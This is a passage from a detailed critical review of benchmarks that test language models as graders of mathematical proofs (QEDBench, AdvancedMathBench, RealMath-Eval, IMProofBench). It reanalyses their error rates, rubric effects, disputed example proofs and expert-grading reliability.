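| Llama 4 Maverick | 660 | 242 | 2.5% | 74.8% | 74% | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-V3's two published error rates are consistent with its pass rate. It passed 87.7% of the 677 proofs that the experts passed and 39.6% of the 323 that they failed, or about 722 in total. For the other two judges, the harshness rate (the share of expert-passed proofs that the judge failed) can be calculated from the pass rate and the leniency rate (the share of expert-failed proofs that the judge passed). GPT-5.2 Pro passed 741 proofs, including 123 that the experts had failed. It therefore passed 618 of the 677 expert-passed proofs and failed the other 59, or 8.7%.

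Gonzalez and colleagues publish agreement figures for the course-specific rubric, so the method can be checked against them. For every judge, applying the same arithmetic to the error rates under that rubric gives an agreement figure within about half a percentage point of the published one.

DeepSeek-V3 matches the experts' pass rate best because its errors partly cancel out. It wrongly failed 83 proofs and wrongly passed 128, so it passed only 45 more than the experts did. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors, 182 instead of 211, but a larger share of them were wrong passes, so it passed 64 more than the experts. GPT-5.2 Pro is the better judge of a single proof, but its verdicts still need care because the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

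A judge that passed every solution would agree with the experts 67.7% of the time, so Maverick's 74% is a poor result. This weakness doesn't show in exact agreement on the six-step scale, where Maverick gave the same score as the expert for 48.8% of the solutions, slightly more than GPT-5.2 Pro's 47.5%. Experts gave most solutions high scores, so a judge that nearly always gives high scores will often match them.

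The preprint's abstract gives score inflation of up to +0.36 for Maverick and up to +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, which are the largest values in any single field. Over all fields, the experts' average score was 0.795, Maverick's was 0.901 and Claude's was 0.856, so average inflation was about 0.11 for Maverick and 0.06 for Claude.

### What changing the rubric did

GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one, with mean absolute errors of 0.13 and 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues call this *rubric insensitivity* and conclude that a judge's built-in standard for a good proof largely overrides its instructions.

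The two correlations can't support that conclusion. The experts graded only with the expert rubric, so both correlations measure the judge's agreement with the same human grades. A judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly should diverge from those grades wherever the rubrics differ. A small change could mean that GPT-5.2 Pro didn't apply the new rules, that the two rubrics were similar, as in the graph example, or that few solutions broke the additional rules. A uniform drop in the judge's scores also wouldn't change the correlation.

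Comparing each judge's pass rates under the two rubrics is more direct. The published error rates imply that DeepSeek-V3's pass rate fell from 72% to 68%, GPT-5.2 Pro's from 74% to 71% and Maverick's from 90% to 89%. DeepSeek-V3 therefore responded to the stricter rubric, and GPT-5.2 Pro somewhat less. Some of these changes count as new mistakes and raised DeepSeek-V3's harshness rate from 12.3% to 16.1%, but some of the additional proofs it failed may have deserved to fail under the stricter rubric.

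The full results for the course-specific rubric are as follows.

| Judge | Harshness rate | Leniency rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 7.7% | 41.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11.0% | 34.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.9% | 41.5% | 81.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.1% | 39.4% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 35.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.4% | 72.1% | 74.9% |

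The three judges with the lowest agreement are models that don't normally reason at length before they answer. The prompt allowed only a score, so they had to grade each proof without first working through it. GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini and Grok can reason internally before they reply. Part of the gap in agreement may therefore come from the prompt, and letting every judge write out its checks before scoring would show how much.

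The experiment also has no condition without a rubric, so it can't show whether rubrics help judges. On ProofBench, marking schemes helped every judge. Researchers could test whether judges follow a course's rules by selecting proofs that break those rules and having experts, as well as the judges, grade them under both rubrics.

### Differences between fields

The solvers did best where proofs follow a known procedure. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every ODE problem, but Claude's pass rate fell to 27.3% in combinatorics and 15.8% in graph theory. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's pass rate in combinatorics was 9.1%.

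The judges' bias also changed with the field. In combinatorics, Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average and Qwen 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower and Grok 4 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that look rigorous, and that in complex analysis experts accept unstated steps in familiar integrals while judges require them to be written out.

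Some of this pattern would appear even if a judge treated all fields alike. If DeepSeek-V3 always passed 39.6% of bad proofs and failed 12.3% of good ones, its pass rate would be about 14 percentage points too high in a field where experts failed half the proofs, and about 7 points too low in a field where they failed a tenth. The judge would look lenient in combinatorics, where solvers did badly, and harsh in complex analysis, where they did well. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If a wrongly failed proof typically loses 0.25 to 0.5, failing 12% of the good ones would lower the average score by only 0.03 to 0.06, well short of 0.14.

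Differences in the experts' strictness may account for some of the rest. They graded only in their own fields, so a strict combinatorialist and a generous complex analyst would produce the same pattern as a judge whose standards changed between fields. Having several experts grade the same proofs in each field would help separate the two explanations.

The samples are also small. The published pass rates in combinatorics are all multiples of one eleventh, so the field probably has 11 problems. Graph theory has 19. The researchers present Gemini 3.0 Pro's pass rates of 72.7% in combinatorics and 89.5% in graph theory as evidence that its skill doesn't transfer. Those rates probably come from 8 of 11 problems and 17 of 19, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

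### A disputed step in algebra

Gonzalez and colleagues discuss several proofs on which judges and experts disagreed. One is a solution by o3-deep-research to the problem Abstract Algebra 11. Judging by the experts' comments, the task was to prove that the number systems ℚ(√3) and ℚ(√5) are not isomorphic. ℚ(√5) consists of the numbers *a* + *b*√5 with *a* and *b* rational, and ℚ(√3) is defined similarly. An isomorphism φ between them would match their elements one to one and preserve addition and multiplication.

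The usual proof first shows that φ leaves every rational number unchanged. It then writes φ(√3) = *a* + *b*√5 and squares both sides:

3 = *a*² + 5*b*² + 2*ab*√5

Since √5 is irrational, 2*ab* must be 0, so *a* or *b* is 0. Then 3 or 3/5 is the square of a rational number, which is impossible.

The dispute concerns the first step, where o3 wrote that φ(*q*) = *q*φ(1) = *q* for a rational number *q*. The expert called this circular. Preserving multiplication gives φ(*q*) = φ(*q*)φ(1), and replacing φ(*q*) on the right with *q* assumes what the solver is trying to prove. The expert gave the solution 0.5. All seven judges missed the error, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that gave the solution 1.0.

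The step is easy to repair. Since φ preserves addition and φ(1) = 1, φ(*m*) = *m* for every whole number *m*. Adding φ(*m*/*n*) to itself *n* times gives φ(*m*) = *m*, so φ(*m*/*n*) = *m*/*n*. The same reasoning shows that φ(*q*) = *q*φ(1) for any map that preserves addition. A more generous reader could therefore take o3's line as a correct use of a standard fact, stated without proof. That reader might deduct 0.1 for the omission, or nothing, since the expert rubric allows steps that are trivial to a specialist.

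In the main text, the researchers describe the flaw as fatal and say that the expert considered the proof invalid in its core logic. But in the full comment, which is in the appendix, the expert begins by calling the main idea "essentially correct". The expert also objects that "either … or" should mean that exactly one of the alternatives holds. Mathematicians commonly use the phrase to allow both, so another grader would probably not have deducted anything for it.

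The other solvers' grades on this problem are also strict. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro each got 0.75, partly because they didn't justify the claim that φ fixes the rationals. On the general scale, failing to explain a fact is an oversight, which earns 0.9. The judges may have missed a real error in o3's proof, or they may have noticed the shortcut and considered it harmless, and a score of 1.0 doesn't show which. Asking each judge whether that line is valid, and why, would be more informative.

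### Finite and infinite graphs

The problem Algorithms 33 is about cuts in graphs. A cut is the set of all edges between two groups into which the graph's vertices are divided. It is minimal if it is non-empty and contains no smaller non-empty cut. The solver must show that every cut is a union of minimal cuts that share no edges.

If a cut in a graph isn't minimal, it contains a minimal cut. Removing that minimal cut leaves another cut with fewer edges, to which the same argument applies. In a finite graph, this process must stop. GPT-5 Pro assumed that the graph was finite and argued by induction. The expert gave its proof 0.25 because the problem didn't state this assumption, while most judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, gave it 1.0.

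The theorem holds for infinite graphs, and a short proof avoids induction. Suppose the graph is connected and the cut separates vertex sets A and B. Let C be a connected component of the graph formed by A alone. Deleting C from the whole graph leaves one or more connected components. For each such component D, the edges between C and D form a minimal cut, because D and the rest of the graph are both connected. Every edge of the original cut belongs to exactly one such pair of C and D. If the graph isn't connected, the same argument applies to each of its components.

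So the expert was right that GPT-5 Pro had proved less than the most general statement. But algorithms textbooks usually deal with finite graphs, and many graph theorists take "graph" to mean a finite graph unless the author says otherwise. A grader who follows that convention would consider the assumption harmless and could give full marks. The score of 0.25 is low even for a reader who wants infinite graphs, since on the general scale it indicates little understanding of the problem. The same expert gave 0.25 to Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also because of finiteness. Adding the word "finite" or "infinite" to the problem would have prevented the dispute.

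Stating the problem formally would have forced its author to make that choice. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), an essay responding to QEDBench, calls the benchmark careful but argues that it measures the wrong thing, because if someone can formalise a proof in Lean, a judge need only decide whether the formal theorem is the intended one. The argument fits Algorithms 33, where the dispute was about the theorem, not a step in the proof. It fits less well when the grader also wants to know whether a written proof explains enough for its readers.

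### Whether judges and experts read the same text

Gonzalez and colleagues claim that language-model judges give credit to proofs that have barely begun. For Algorithms 19, the judges' comments describe a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that restates the theorem and breaks off at "We prove both directions separatel[y]". Five judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. According to the preprint, human graders correctly gave such fragments 0.

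But the expert who gave Claude's solution 0 wrote that one direction of the proof is false and that the solver either invented facts or failed to consider every case. The expert must therefore have read more than the opening sentence.

The expert's and the judges' comments on Algorithms 33 don't match either. The expert described GPT-5 Pro's proof as constructive and explained how it used finiteness to terminate. Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 commented that the text stops partway through the definitions. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which gave the proof 1.0, wrote that it saw no gaps "in the provided portion". For DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solution, the expert mentioned Zorn's lemma and induction, but the judges described an unrelated proof about matchings in bipartite graphs. For the same model's solution to Algorithms 5, the expert discussed the number of connected sets of vertices, but the judges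 described a proof that every tree has two leaves.

The researchers attribute the truncated texts to solvers that hit their output limits or failed during generation. That can't explain why an expert read steps that the judges reported as missing. The judges may have received truncated or wrong files when they graded, in which case their scores aren't comparable with the experts'. Alternatively, they may have graded complete proofs and received truncated ones only in the second prompt, which asked for a justification. That would explain some odd comments, such as one in which Claude Opus 4.5 calls its own score of 0.75 generous because the solution contains no proof. The scores might then be sound, but the comments wouldn't explain them. Both faults may also have occurred.

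In at least one case, a judge that saw more of the text found the error. The expert failed o3's solution to Algorithms 5 because of a false bound, N_L(*v*) ≤ *d*(*d* − 1)^(L−1), on the number of connected sets of L vertices that contain a given vertex *v*. According to the preprint's discussion, GPT-5.2 Pro missed this error, and its only criticism was that the proof stopped partway. But another published comment by GPT-5.2 Pro, on a solution by o3 to the same problem, quotes the bound, calls it false in general, and explains that it undercounts the sets. That comment gives the solution 0.5, while the expert gave 0.25.

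There is still evidence that judges are too generous towards incomplete work. The scale required a judge that graded a text with no argument to give it a 0. GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 to a file that contained only the problem and an error message, and justified this as credit for participation. It also gave 0.25 to an off-topic proof for having a coherent structure. Partial credit of this kind raises a judge's average score but not its leniency rate, because even 0.75 is a fail. So it can't explain why GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that experts failed. Regrading after checking that every judge and expert received identical files would show how much of that figure is genuine.

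### The expert grades

Gonzalez and colleagues call the experts' grades a human consensus. They don't report how many experts graded each proof or how often two experts agreed, and the published comments give one expert score per solution. Without a second grade, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.2 Pro's 82% agreement is higher or lower than a second expert's would be.

Expert errors can greatly affect leniency rates. Suppose the experts caught every bad proof but wrongly failed one good proof in ten. For them to fail 32.3% of all proofs, about 75% of the proofs would have to be good, and the experts would wrongly fail about 7.5% of the total. A perfect judge would pass those proofs, so its leniency rate would be 7.5 / 32.3, or 23%.

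Some published grades suggest that experts failed proofs that the rubric would have passed. The task in Abstract Algebra 32 is to prove that the polynomials with integer coefficients and those with real coefficients form non-isomorphic rings. All five solvers got 0.75. The expert called one proof "basically correct" and another the best of the five. The complaints about the best one include unnecessary notation and a missing reference for the fact that the real numbers are uncountable. If such an omission counts as an oversight, the proof deserves 0.9, and a judge would have been right to pass it.

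GPT-5 Pro lost a quarter of the marks on Abstract Algebra 15, a classification of the groups of order 50, because it stated without proof that a group of order 25 is either cyclic or a product of two cyclic groups of order 5. The omission resembles the earlier example about groups of order *p*². The expert considered the result well known but not trivial. However, the judges' prompt for the expert rubric included an instruction to allow standard graduate-level theorems.

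Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the experts enforced course rules missing from the expert rubric, often deducting between 0.5 and 0.75. They present this as a human strength that the model judges lack. But the judges had different instructions, so the experiment itself created at least part of the gap by having experts and judges apply different standards.

The experts weren't always consistent. Number Theory 9 asks for a result about prime numbers that becomes pointless if the solver assumes the prime number theorem. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both assumed it and received identical comments, but GPT-5 Pro got 0.25 and Claude got 0.5. On one research-level problem in discrete mathematics, an expert said that Gemini 3.0 Pro's answer shouldn't count as a proof, but gave it 0.5 for finding and summarising the right paper. The expert awarded these points because the problem was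 so hard, although difficulty isn't a criterion in the rubric.

A few problems were wrong. In Algorithms 19, the task is to prove that a weighted graph has a unique minimum spanning tree exactly when every cut has a unique lightest edge and every cycle has a unique heaviest one. A minimum spanning tree connects all the vertices at the lowest total weight. A triangle with edges of weight 1, 1 and 2 has only one such tree, made of the two light edges, but the cut separating the vertex where those edges meet from the other two vertices has two lightest edges. GPT-5 Pro correctly identified the statement as false but then offered a proof of an incorrect replacement, and the expert gave it 0.25. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave it 0.75 for the counterexample. Those higher scores are arguably reasonable, even though they look too lenient beside the expert's, because disproving a false theorem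 is most of what a solver could be expected to do.

Combinatorics 6 is also wrong. It counts the permutations of 1 to *n* by their number of descents, the places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The solver must show that the alternating sum of these counts equals the number of alternating permutations, which rise and fall in turn. For *n* = 2 the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, but alternating permutations exist. Under the rubric, solvers should notice this and treat odd and even *n* separately. With about 11 problems in a field, one like this can noticeably change the average bias.

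The rubrics could have distorted the comparison in the other direction. The experts adjusted them to fit their own grading, which gave the judges information about those experts' preferences and probably increased agreement. GPT-5.2 Pro, which had the highest correlation with the experts of all the judges, may also have had an advantage because it had drafted the rubrics. Gonzalez and colleagues mention this risk and note that the experts' revisions would have reduced it.

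### The conference version

In the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, an AI conference, Gonzalez and colleagues report the same 272 problems and the same 74.8% leniency rate for Maverick. They say further statistical analyses rule out several simple explanations for the gap between judges and experts, including judges favouring models from their own family, the coarse scoring scale, and underspecified prompts. Ruling out favouritism towards a judge's own model family doesn't rule out an advantage the judge may have when grading with its own rubrics. The listed analyses concern the judges' behaviour, so they can't replace a second expert grade or a check that all graders read the same text.

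The abstract also reports that Qwen 2.5 Max and Maverick gave higher scores to solutions with denser LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The notation itself may raise these models' scores, or complete proofs may contain more formulas than vague ones. In the second case, the experts' scores would rise with LaTeX density too. Having the models grade the same argument written with more and with less notation would help distinguish the two explanations.

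Newer models have superseded all seven judges. A stronger judge should find more false bounds and circular steps, so the leniency rates are probably out of date. Its agreement with these expert grades could still be well below 100%, because mathematical ability alone is not enough to determine that the author of Algorithms 33 wanted infinite graphs.

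## AdvancedMathBench: judges tested on undergraduate and qualifying-exam proofs

QEDBench's agreement figures compare only the scores that judges and experts gave. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks judges to list the errors they find and compares the lists with experts' notes. Its ProverBench part scores solvers on 245 problems that require proofs, and its VerifierBench part scores judges on 888 model-written proofs that experts have labelled valid or invalid.

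### The problems and the expert labels

The problems come from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams at universities such as Stanford and Tsinghua, textbooks, and the S.-T. Yau contest for university students. Kong and colleagues classify 200 of them as undergraduate level and 45 as qualifying-exam level.

One undergraduate problem concerns two positive semidefinite matrices A and B, which are symmetric real matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The solver must prove that AB = 0 exactly when its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 0. One direction is obvious. For the other, let P and Q be the positive semidefinite square roots of A and B, so that A = P² and B = Q². Then

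tr(AB) = tr(PPQQ) = tr(QPPQ)

and the last expression is the sum of the squares of the entries of PQ. If it is 0, then PQ = 0, and so AB = P(PQ)Q = 0. The proof assumes that the square roots exist, and a grader has to decide whether an undergraduate may assume that.

The instructions don't settle such questions. Solvers may use a result famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, but they get a zero for using results from papers if those results aren't taught in school or early bachelor's courses. That is an odd rule for a doctoral exam. The judges' prompt omits this rule and requires only that each claim be adequately justified.

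Kong and colleagues selected proofs that are hard to judge. Several leading models wrote proofs for each candidate problem, and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, judged each proof several times. The researchers dropped problems whose proofs this judge consistently accepted, along with proofs that were trivial to judge. Judges will therefore make more mistakes on VerifierBench than on ordinary proofs. The screening also puts the models that wrote the candidate proofs at a disadvantage as solvers, because it removed problems they could solve.

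Experts with doctoral-level training then read each proof and recorded two kinds of error. A *fatal* error breaks the argument, while a *recoverable* one needs only a small correction. In one example, the task is to show by a variational argument that the circle has the smallest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The proof shows that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The expert called this fatal because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. Similar reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, since any larger number has a square that is larger still and so cannot be the largest. The objection is correct, but a lecturer who mainly wanted students to set up the variational problem might deduct little for the omission.

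A proof counts as valid only if the expert found no errors of either kind, so a slip in notation makes it invalid. The same proof could get 6 out of 7 on the olympiad scale.

Kong and colleagues don't state how many experts labelled each proof or how often two experts agreed. Annotators who were unsure whether an issue was fatal, recoverable or no error at all flagged the proof for discussion and adjudication. This procedure can settle differences in grading standards, but it won't catch many errors that annotators overlook. The annotators also saw assessments by language models and were told not to trust them by default. Showing them these assessments carries the same risk of bias as the summaries in the Open Proof Corpus.

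### True negative rate and balanced F1

On VerifierBench, the *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of valid proofs that a judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. They are 100% minus the harshness rate and 100% minus the leniency rate. *Hard2Verify* (2025), another test of judges, gives the formula that combines them:

balanced F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR)

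This is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays close to the lower one if they are far apart. The usual F1 score uses precision instead of the true negative rate. The table converts some of the published rates into counts for 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs. The GPT-5.5 figures are for its highest reasoning setting.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1 with reasons checked |
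|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 73 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 71 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67 | 65 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 49 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 39 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 38 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

A judge that accepted every proof would have an average accuracy of 50% on the two groups but a balanced F1 of 0. The choice of measure can change the ranking. Claude's average accuracy is 67% and GPT-5.2's is 66%, but Claude's balanced F1 is more than 11 points lower because it accepted so many invalid proofs. Several judges were lenient, as on QEDBench.

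Like the leniency rate, balanced F1 doesn't show how likely a proof is to be valid when the judge accepts it. If half the proofs being graded are valid, about 75% of those that GPT-5.5 accepts will be valid, but if only a tenth are valid, that figure falls to about 25% while balanced F1 stays the same.

The best judge score that Kong and colleagues highlight, DeepSeek's 65.1, is for the stricter test in the last column, where a judge's reasons must also match the expert's. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the reasons and agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 of every 100 invalid proofs, but only 55 for reasons that matched well enough. The other 18 include lucky guesses, but they may also include real errors that the expert missed. The comparing model is told to treat the expert's notes as the truth and not to grade the proof again, so it would count finding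 such an error against the judge.

### Which errors judges miss

GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 112 proofs. The experts' main complaint was an unjustified leap in 51 of them, a miscalculation in 15, an incomplete argument in 14 and a misreading of the problem in 11. Another 11 cited the wrong earlier step but were otherwise correct, which many graders would forgive. These counts can't show which errors are hardest to notice, because leaps may be the most common error in the collection.

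GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected 95 proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a routine step that the solver had left out. Yet it accepted 65 proofs with leaps or incomplete arguments that the experts rejected. A stricter prompt would probably reduce wrongful acceptances but increase wrongful rejections. Examples of which steps a solver may omit seem more useful, since the judge and the experts apparently disagree about which omissions are acceptable.

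### How a judge produced the solver scores

The best solver, GPT-5.5, scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the qualifying-exam problems. The abstract of *AdvancedMathBench* on Hugging Face gives higher figures, 75.8% and 66.1%, for a set of 296 problems. The paper's results table supports the lower figures, and no human assigned either set of scores.

Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B to judge proofs, using about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs of the ProverBench problems. The judge earned a higher reward the more closely its analysis matched the expert's. Most of the labelled proofs were invalid, which made the judge too harsh. The researchers therefore had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added to the training data about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had approved. Some of these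 are probably still flawed, since both models often accept invalid proofs.

The finished judge grades each proof eight times, with access to the reference solution if there is one. A proof passes only if all eight verdicts are favourable, a rule Kong and colleagues took from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025). ProofGrader, by contrast, takes the median of five marks.

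Kong and colleagues tested the judge on 94 labelled proofs that they had kept out of its training. It accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. These percentages fit only one division of the 94 proofs:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Invalid proofs | 9 | 51 | 60 |

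With so few proofs, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from about 63% to 90%, and for the true negative rate from about 74% to 92%. The test proofs were new to the judge, but it had probably trained on other proofs of the same problems. That is acceptable for scoring ProverBench, but these rates may not hold for other problems.

The judge accepted 23.0% of the invalid proofs on a single reading and still accepted 15.0% on all eight readings, so it often repeats its mistakes, as the inexpensive judges did on olympiad proofs. Adding the repaired proofs to its training had a much larger effect, raising the share of valid proofs accepted on a single reading from 56.8% to 81.4%. For a solver that was right on 70% of problems, this change would have raised the measured score from about 46% to 64%. A solver's absolute score therefore depends heavily on the mixture of proofs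 in the judge's training.

If the final error rates applied to every solver, one that gave valid proofs for a share *t* of the problems would score

0.794*t* + 0.150(1 − *t*)

on average. A perfect solver would score 79.4%, and a difference of 10 points between two solvers would shrink to about 6, but their order wouldn't change. It would be tempting to use this formula to correct the published scores. GPT-5.5's 64.5%, for example, would become 77%. But a solver that proved nothing would score 15% by the same formula, and gpt-oss-120b scored only 2.2% on the qualifying-exam problems. The judge must be better at rejecting that model's proofs than the test suggests, presumably because Kong and colleagues chose the test proofs for their difficulty.

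The ranking can change if the judge's error rates differ between solvers. On the undergraduate problems, Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 59.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro third with 54.0%. Suppose both had really solved 65% of them. If the judge accepted 84% of Claude's valid proofs and 76% of DeepSeek's, and 15% of the invalid proofs by each, the scores would be about 60% and 55%. The whole gap could therefore come from how the judge treats two writing styles, and a test with only 34 valid proofs is too small to rule that out. The judge might instead favour GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, because they helped to choose its examples of valid proofs. Experts could check by grading, say, 50 randomly chosen proofs from each leading solver without knowing the judge's verdicts.

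Chance matters too, especially on the 45 qualifying-exam problems. GPT-5.5 scored 48.9% on these, equivalent to 22 problems, while Claude and DeepSeek each scored 40.0%, or 18 problems. Kong and colleagues say the scores average four attempts per problem, but their error analysis lists 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5, exactly the number its two scores imply for one attempt per problem. A four-problem lead on one attempt is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at this level.

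### From model-written to human-written solutions

Language models wrote all the proofs in both parts of AdvancedMathBench. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do as well on human writing. It used 224 student answers to 14 high-school exam problems, which are below university level and cover topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. For comparison, a mixture of mostly small language models wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems, and experts graded both sets. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the answer.

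Mao and colleagues report the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the judge's and the expert's scores, so one score that is off by 4 points counts as much as sixteen that are off by 1.

| Judge | Mean squared error, students | Mean squared error, models | Exact agreement, students | Exact agreement, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 37.9% | 57.8% |
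| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 33.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 25.9% | 37.4% |

The headline squared error of about 2.96, which is Gemini's, corresponds to a typical difference of 1.7 points on problems worth 14 points in the published examples. Every judge did worse on the students' work, though for DeepSeek the difference in squared error was small. Unclear marking rules can't be the main reason, because when a second person graded 50 of the student answers without seeing the original scores, the two humans agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by more than a point.

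Mao and colleagues suggest that judges grade students' mistakes badly because these are more varied and less familiar than the mistakes models make. They converted passages with errors into vectors that represent the passages' meaning, and found that the models' errors formed tighter clusters than the students'. They also measured how well a small language model could predict the next step of a flawed solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictability averaged 0.33 for the models' errors and 0.11 for the students'. These differences don't establish that unfamiliar reasoning caused the bad grades. A more direct test would check whether judges are least accurate on the student answers that are hardest to predict.

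The individual cases suggest that Gemini and the expert applied different standards. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which their scores differed by at least 2 points. They attributed 26 of the differences to how severely to punish an error, 20 to gaps in logic and 18 to missing or badly presented steps. In one problem, a sequence starts with *a*₁ = *t*, and each later term is 1 more than three times the sum of all the terms before it. The student had to find the *t* for which the sequence is geometric, and checked only the first three terms, which gave *t* = 1. The answer lacked a one-line argument that subtracts the rule for one term from the rule for the next to show that every term after the second is four times the one before. The student also made a mistake in a later sum. Gemini identified both faults but gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

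Gemini's prompt encouraged this generosity by telling judges to focus on understanding and to give credit for correct reasoning even if the presentation was poor. The same prompt would do less harm on the models' solutions, because Mao and colleagues had asked those models to show clear reasoning and all necessary calculations. Students leave more out under exam conditions. Their handwritten answers also went through text recognition and translation, which may have introduced errors that the researchers' checks missed.

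Rewriting the students' answers in a textbook style left 64 of the 72 answers that Gemini had misjudged by at least 2 points still that far off. The rewriting kept every omission, so it tested the effect of style but not of missing steps. Showing judges two graded answers to the same problem didn't help much either, although two examples can't convey every deduction in a marking scheme. To separate the explanations, researchers could have experts fill in the routine steps in student answers without correcting the errors, then have both humans and judges grade the new versions.

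A lecturer who wanted to use ProverBench's judge on exam scripts would need to test it on human proofs first. The judge was trained on proofs from models told to explain every step and divide the proof into numbered parts, which few students do. New AI solvers may also write differently from those models, so the judge needs fresh expert-graded proofs from them too.

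## IMProofBench: problem authors grade research-level answers

In IMProofBench, the mathematician who wrote a problem also grades the answers to it. That makes sense at research level, where few other people may be able to follow a solution, but it means the score on each problem usually depends on one person's opinion.

### The problems and the grading form

The current version has 77 problems by 44 mathematicians. The problems range from questions for a graduate oral exam to open research questions, and the most common subject is algebraic geometry, the organisers' own field. An organiser and an outside mathematician review each problem and accept it only when neither has further objections. The problems are private, so solvers are less likely to have seen them, but outsiders can't regrade the answers.

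Solvers can search the web and use mathematical software before they submit a proof. The problem's author reads the proof beside a sample solution. The grading page labels the answers A, B, C and so on, and shows which model wrote each one only after the author has graded them all. Authors can try out a draft problem on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 up to 20 times a day, so some may recognise the style of another OpenAI model despite the blinding.

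The main grade runs from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. Schmitt and colleagues originally planned to give each problem a marking scheme that distributed 100 points and set penalties for particular mistakes. The form they built has only the four grades, eight yes-or-no marks, and a box where problem authors can note their own conventions, such as counting errors with matrices as calculation errors. The notes help an author grade all the answers to a problem consistently, but two authors can still adopt different conventions.

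In one published sample problem, the task is to find the number N_g of stable graphs of genus *g* with exactly three edges. A stable graph is a connected graph, possibly with loops and repeated edges, whose vertices are each labelled with a non-negative whole number. At least three edge ends must meet at any vertex labelled 0. The genus is the number of independent cycles plus the sum of the labels. For genus 2 there are two such graphs, both with two vertices labelled 0. In one, three edges join the vertices, and in the other, a single edge joins them and each vertex has a loop.

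The solver has to find a closed formula for N_g. For *g* ≥ 3, the author's answer is a cubic polynomial whose last two coefficients depend on the remainder when *g* is divided by 6. GPT-5 worked out that the formula must have this shape, computed some values and found the coefficients by interpolation. The author gave the answer a 3. Interpolation proves the formula only if the solver has established its shape, so a strict grader would examine that step closely. The author had solved the problem in the same way and may have been more willing to accept it.

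Grok 4 submitted a brief sketch whose formula still contained a sum of *g* − 2 terms, and it received a 2. A grader who considered such a sum good enough might have given it a 3, while one who wanted a fully written argument might have given it a 1.

### How often two graders agreed

To test the grading, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same answers independently, which produced 144 pairs of grades. Of these, 81 matched, 48 differed by one point and 15 differed by two or three, giving the agreement figures cited earlier of 56.2% exact and 89.6% within one point. In the paper's main text, Schmitt and colleagues describe agreement on the progress grade as high, at about 90%, but this figure counts grades one point apart as agreeing.

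Cohen's kappa for these comparisons depends on how often the graders used each grade. If they used all four equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa about 0.42. If half the grades were 0, 30% were 1 and the rest were split evenly between 2 and 3, chance agreement would be 36% and kappa about 0.32.

Weighted kappa would be higher, because most of the disagreements were small. If the graders used the four grades equally often, quadratic weighted kappa would be about 0.70 if the 15 larger differences were all two points, and about 0.49 if they were all three. The higher estimate is not far below the 0.76 that Ospanov and colleagues found for two experts using an olympiad marking scheme.

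The 144 comparisons are not independent. When three people grade an answer, they form three pairs, and a mistake by one of them affects two of the pairs. Two people who grade several answers to the same problem also apply the same standards each time.

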